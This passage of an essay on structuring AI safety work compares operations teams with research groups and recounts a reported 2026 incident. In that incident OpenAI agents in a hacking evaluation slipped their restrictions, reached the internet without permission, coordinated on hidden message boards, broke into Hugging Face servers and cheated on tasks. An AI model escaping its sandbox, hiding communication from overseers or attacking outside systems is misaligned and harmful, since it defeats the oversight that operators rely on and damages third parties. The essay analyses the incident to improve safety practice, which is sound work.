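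OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Staff who want to object to a launch may therefore need to know which document contains the promise they rely on.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. On December 3, the administration said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

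Controls and audits suit operations teams because an auditor can check their procedures against written rules. Having a research group could be enough to satisfy the accord, but an auditor would find it hard to check whether the group was asking the right questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had safety teams for years, so the auditors are likely to matter more there than another team. The auditors will need access to the people who object to launches as well as to the approved paperwork. The companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards exist.

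## Preparing in advance or learning from failures in use

Managers have to decide how much to find out before a model is used and how much to learn from what goes wrong afterward. People who favor operations teams usually argue for learning from failures, while people who favor research groups argue for preparing for them. Each argument depends on all three of its premises.

| The argument for operations teams | The argument for research groups |
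|---|---|
| Use reveals failures that tests miss | Some failures can't be undone, or nobody will notice them |
| Early failures are small enough to survive | Researchers can study these failures beforehand on present models |
| The fixes hold for later systems | The results arrive in time, and people use them |

### OpenAI's defense of iterative deployment

The best-known defense of learning from use is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, which compares two ways AI might develop. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers get no practice on similar systems, so they should treat present models with far more caution than they seem to need. If AGI is one point in a series of gradually improving systems, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had come to believe the gradual account. It cited GPT-2, a language model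 it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of the older, more cautious approach.

A good argument for learning from failures in use is that a developer that kept its models in the laboratory for five years would eventually release five years' worth of surprises at once, to people who had never used anything similar.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI about five months earlier, objected on X that the company had misdescribed its own history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version and sharing what it learned along the way. Brundage considered this an early case of iterative deployment and said the approach didn't depend on expecting a sudden jump. He conceded that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but said OpenAI couldn't have known that at the time.

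Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the document treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". NASA's managers had put a similar burden on the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing.

The disagreement about GPT-2 matters because two different policies are both called iterative deployment. A company can release a little, see what happens, and release more only if the results are good, or it can release on schedule and fix whatever breaks. The company can learn from both, but only the first policy gives it a regular opportunity to stop.

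Another critic, the blogger thezvi, thought the document was strong given its assumptions, though he strongly disagreed with several of them (*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). OpenAI also expected that some future models might be too risky for an ordinary release, and that it would probably test those in secure, controlled settings. The breach of Hugging Face, however, began in a setting that OpenAI had thought was secure and controlled.

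### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models got around the company's restrictions for about two months before anyone connected the models with an attack on another company. OpenAI gave most of the dates for this period in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody |
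| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team, which saw some of this and some use of the message board |
| June 27 | A security alert led to the agents, and the evaluation continued | On-call staff |
| July 5 | OpenAI took a damaged internal service offline after an outage | Incident leaders, who didn't know about the message board |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resumed | Staff running the evaluations |
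| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not which model was responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI started an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
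| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement | Everyone |

The alert on July 19 was about agents that had also begun attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without those attacks, OpenAI's security staff would have had no alert to investigate that day. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.

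Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The investigators might well have identified OpenAI soon without its help.

The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to Axios, they had also been able to read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

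OpenAI stopped the active evaluations soon after investigating the alert, but shutting down the models took longer. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every job using the family of internal models involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On July 29 staff shut down another saved version they had missed. To stop a model in an emergency, a company evidently needs to know where all the copies are.

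Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face soon published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. OpenAI described more of the incident at a security conference on August 5 and published its full report on August 26, 36 days after admitting involvement. The delay is understandable in an investigation this large, but other developers were running similar evaluations in the meantime. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had reached real systems, and that both paused some evaluations.

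The same day, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the attack but leave out the team that saw the message board in May, the decision to continue in June and the alert in July, so the outside report covers the models' behavior much better than the company's own conduct.

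Both companies then changed their operations. The attack had taken place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is tightening its rules for responding to alerts and building a way to stop every evaluation of a given kind at once.

### Do failures teach enough?

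The breach supports the premise that running a model reveals failures that planned tests miss, as OpenAI's long-running model had already shown. But this failure would have been hard to find by watching customers use the models. In OpenAI's experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. The evaluation had fewer protections because its purpose was to measure how well the models could hack. A team that learned only from public use would have missed the most dangerous version of the behavior, so teams also have to learn from the live systems that their company uses for training and testing.

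Learning from a failure also requires someone to recognize it. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorized internet access on May 26 and the alert on July 19, though people saw parts of the problem twice in between. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

It is harder to say whether early failures are small enough to survive. Hugging Face recovered from this one, and no injuries have been reported. But OpenAI didn't choose the size of the failure, as it can when it releases a product to a thousand customers before a million. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and they stopped short of greater damage partly because it wouldn't have helped them. Some also refused to take part. A company's own experience will always seem to support this premise, because any company still in business has survived all its failures so far.

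Events in July counted against the premise that fixes hold for later systems. OpenAI's security staff removed the exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the damaged service, which also erased the message board. By July 8, a day after the evaluations resumed, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. The same internal model was mainly responsible both times, so the fixes had not held even for the existing system.

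Broader fixes may last longer. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning doesn't have to be designed for the specific software the model will attack next, and OpenAI now requires one for all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. Astra's clean results in the simulated breach are also encouraging. But OpenAI built that simulation after seeing the real failure, and the monitors will be less useful if later models write down less of their reasoning. An operations team can usually fix a failure it has seen within days, but finding out which other cases the fix covers takes more work.

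### Can researchers prepare in time?

The strongest argument for research groups is that some failures can't be undone, so it makes no sense to wait and learn from them. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't reverse an epidemic or recall a model once strangers have copies of it.

Unnoticed failures are less dramatic, but there is better evidence for them. Since July, OpenAI has been searching 50 petabytes of records for other things its agents did without permission, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI has notified the operators of at least six Australian government websites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes that OpenAI's agents edited its sites without approval and may have contributed to a partial outage in May. A team can't learn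 from failures it discovers only months later, after it has trained several more models.

Researchers could, to a large extent, have studied the July failure beforehand. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A researcher could have asked months earlier what a persistent agent does when it can't solve its task. OpenAI accidentally created that situation on May 8, when it gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on web pages the agent couldn't open. The agent spent a long time on the task and tried to get around its restrictions.

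OpenAI also found signs in the data when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model. Agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, which may have taught the model to do more of it.

However, OpenAI's researchers found these patterns only after adjusting their monitors to look for what had happened at Hugging Face. Before July, they would have had to pick these patterns out from everything else that was slightly odd. Agents working together as a "swarm" would have been even harder to predict. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which models were allowed to cooperate. Researchers can use present models to prepare for a problem only if those models already have some version of it and somebody thinks to look for it.

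The research argument is weakest on whether results arrive in time and people use them. Here the research had arrived in time, but OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on these evaluations. Another year of research on better monitors wouldn't have changed that.

Research is also necessary after a failure. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehavior by AI agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data, train again and see whether the behavior changes. This work would take far longer than restoring a service, but it may explain why a model tried to obtain passwords, which a post-mortem limited to passwords and servers would not.

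### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable.

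A small example shows when he would be right. Suppose one generation of models causes eight incidents, each doing one unit of harm. The company learns from them and halves the number of incidents in every new generation, but each incident does three times as much harm as before:

8 × 1 = 8

4 × 3 = 12

2 × 9 = 18

1 × 27 = 27

After three new generations there is only one incident, but total harm has more than tripled. A manager who looked only at the number of incidents would think safety was improving quickly. In general, if fixes multiply the number of incidents by r and greater capability multiplies the harm from each by g, total harm rises whenever r × g exceeds 1. If the harm per incident grew by half each generation instead of tripling, the total would fall from 8 to about 3.4, and OpenAI's approach would look good.

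Nobody has measured r or g for AI, partly because companies don't know how many failures they have missed. Robinson is therefore warning about a trend that may or may not be happening. The Hugging Face breach fits that trend, since a chatbot from 2023 couldn't have carried it out, but one large incident doesn't establish a rate of growth. The calculation also adds up harm across incidents, and a falling total would not be very reassuring if one incident could be bad enough to end the series.

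Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. Constantin quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns.

This supports operations teams as well as research groups. Running a nuclear plant is operations work, done much more strictly than at an internet company. The staff follow procedures, practice for emergencies and stop work when something looks wrong. OpenAI's biggest mistakes in June and July were also operational. Responders let a suspicious run continue, and a warning didn't reach the people who needed it. A reactor operator would probably understand both mistakes more easily than an interpretability researcher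 would.

But a nuclear plant can rely on procedures because physicists and engineers worked out beforehand how a reactor can fail, and its design stays much the same for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, and Robinson himself described the industry's measures of whether a model shares human values as "coarse". He also warned that models are getting better at recognizing tests. Strict procedures can't make up for measures that don't work, so his proposal also needs research and enough time to finish it.

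Robinson's examples also complicate his objection to trial and error. Commercial aviation became safe partly because people investigated crashes and changed planes, training and rules afterward. But the harm from each crash, however terrible, was limited to the people on board and nearby. An AI company can investigate its failures in the same way, but it can't be sure that the harm from each one will be similarly limited.

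OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI had just canceled GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, which supports his claim. The August pause supports it less, because it was partly a response to a breach. Pusateri also promised better monitoring earlier in training and more work with outside evaluators. These are worthwhile changes, but Robinson thought companies also needed stronger outside incentives for safety.

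He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about big changes, let alone make them, a problem probably familiar to Google's reliability engineers in Zürich.

### Why organizations neglect exploration

James March gave a general explanation for this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He used "exploration" to mean searching for and experimenting with new possibilities, and "exploitation" to mean refining and using what an organization already knows. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from its results will tend to do more of it, even if this harms the organization in the long run.

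March illustrated part of the problem with a computer simulation of an organization with 50 members. The world had 30 features, each either 1 or −1, and every member had a belief about each feature or no opinion. The organization also had a "code", its official set of beliefs, which started with no opinion on anything. In each period, members adopted the code's beliefs with a certain probability. The code in turn learned from members whose beliefs were more accurate than its own. If k more of these members disagreed with the code than agreed with it on some feature, the chance that the code would change its belief was:

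1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is how readily the code learns. With p at 0.5 and k at 3, for example, the chance is 87.5%.

Averaged over 80 runs, the organization ended up with more accurate beliefs when its members adopted the code slowly. Fast learners soon agreed with one another, even about things that were false, which left no differing beliefs to update the code with. Some turnover helped when members learned quickly, because newcomers knew different things from the people they replaced, even though they knew less on average.

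This is a reason to worry about moving every safety researcher into a product group, where they may soon share its assumptions. It also supports Robinson's point about hiring people from aviation and nuclear power, who would know much less about language models than existing staff. But in March's simulation, members can't test a belief for themselves, and a wrong belief never causes a disaster. Exploration and exploitation also don't match research groups and operations teams exactly, since a research group can spend years refining a favorite method and an on-call engineer can discover something new.

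Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman compared ways of doing both in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004). They looked at 35 attempts by 15 business units in nine industries to launch breakthrough products or services, and sorted the attempts by organizational structure.

| Structure | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the company's ordinary departments | 7 | About a quarter |
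| Cross-functional team inside the company but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Separate unit outside the company's organization and management | 4 | None |
| Separate unit whose leaders belong to the company's senior management ("ambidextrous") | 15 | More than 90% |

The successful units had their own habits and staff, but senior managers made sure the units could use the larger company's money, skills and customers. In eight cases, a company switched from one of the other structures to an ambidextrous one, and results improved substantially in seven. Three companies switched in the opposite direction, and two of them did substantially worse.

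These differences are striking, but they come from only 35 projects, and nobody assigned the structures at random. A company that gives a new unit a place among its senior managers probably believes in the project and gives it more money, which might explain much of its success. Companies also tend to reorganize after a bad year, when results would often have improved anyway. And success for these projects meant launching something, which a safety team sometimes needs to prevent.

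The most useful finding for AI companies is that the four separate but unsupported units failed. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in a similar position because it never got the computing power it was promised, so its fate is poor evidence against separate research groups in general. Anthropic's Safeguards Labs is closer to the ambidextrous structure, because operations teams are ready to take the projects that work. Safeguards Labs is too new for outsiders to know whether this arrangement succeeds.

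### Which model suits which danger?

The two approaches suit different dangers, though a single danger can have features that favor both. An operations team should take the lead on a new jailbreak, because the failure is familiar, feedback is quick, and the company can usually recover. Deception by a much more capable model may produce no feedback until it is too late, so researchers have to start early. The hardest case is a model due for release next month that could fail in a way the company couldn't undo. Researchers don't have enough time, and an operations team can't safely learn by experience. Better organization won't solve that problem, so the company has to delay the model or refuse to release it.

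| Condition | Which model does better | What a mixed structure must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure | Operations, because staff can write a test or an alert for it | Engineers' time to install the alert everywhere the model runs, including in evaluations |
| Unknown failure | Research for a deliberate search, though operations staff may see it first | Time to follow up strange observations, and a person who collects them from every team |
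| Fast feedback | Operations, because each fix soon shows whether it works | The on-call staff's authority to stop a run without waiting for an explanation |
| Slow feedback | Research, because alerts will come too late | Projects that may have nothing to report for months |
| Recoverable failure | Operations, with small releases and honest post-mortems | Research into the cause after the service is working again |
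| Unrecoverable failure | Research before use, then very strict operations | The power to refuse a launch while an important question remains open |
| Short time before the next model | Operations, using methods that already exist | A few researchers who don't have to work on the launch |
| Long time before the next model | Research, because there is time to find a general solution | Computing power for the research and engineers to put the results into use |
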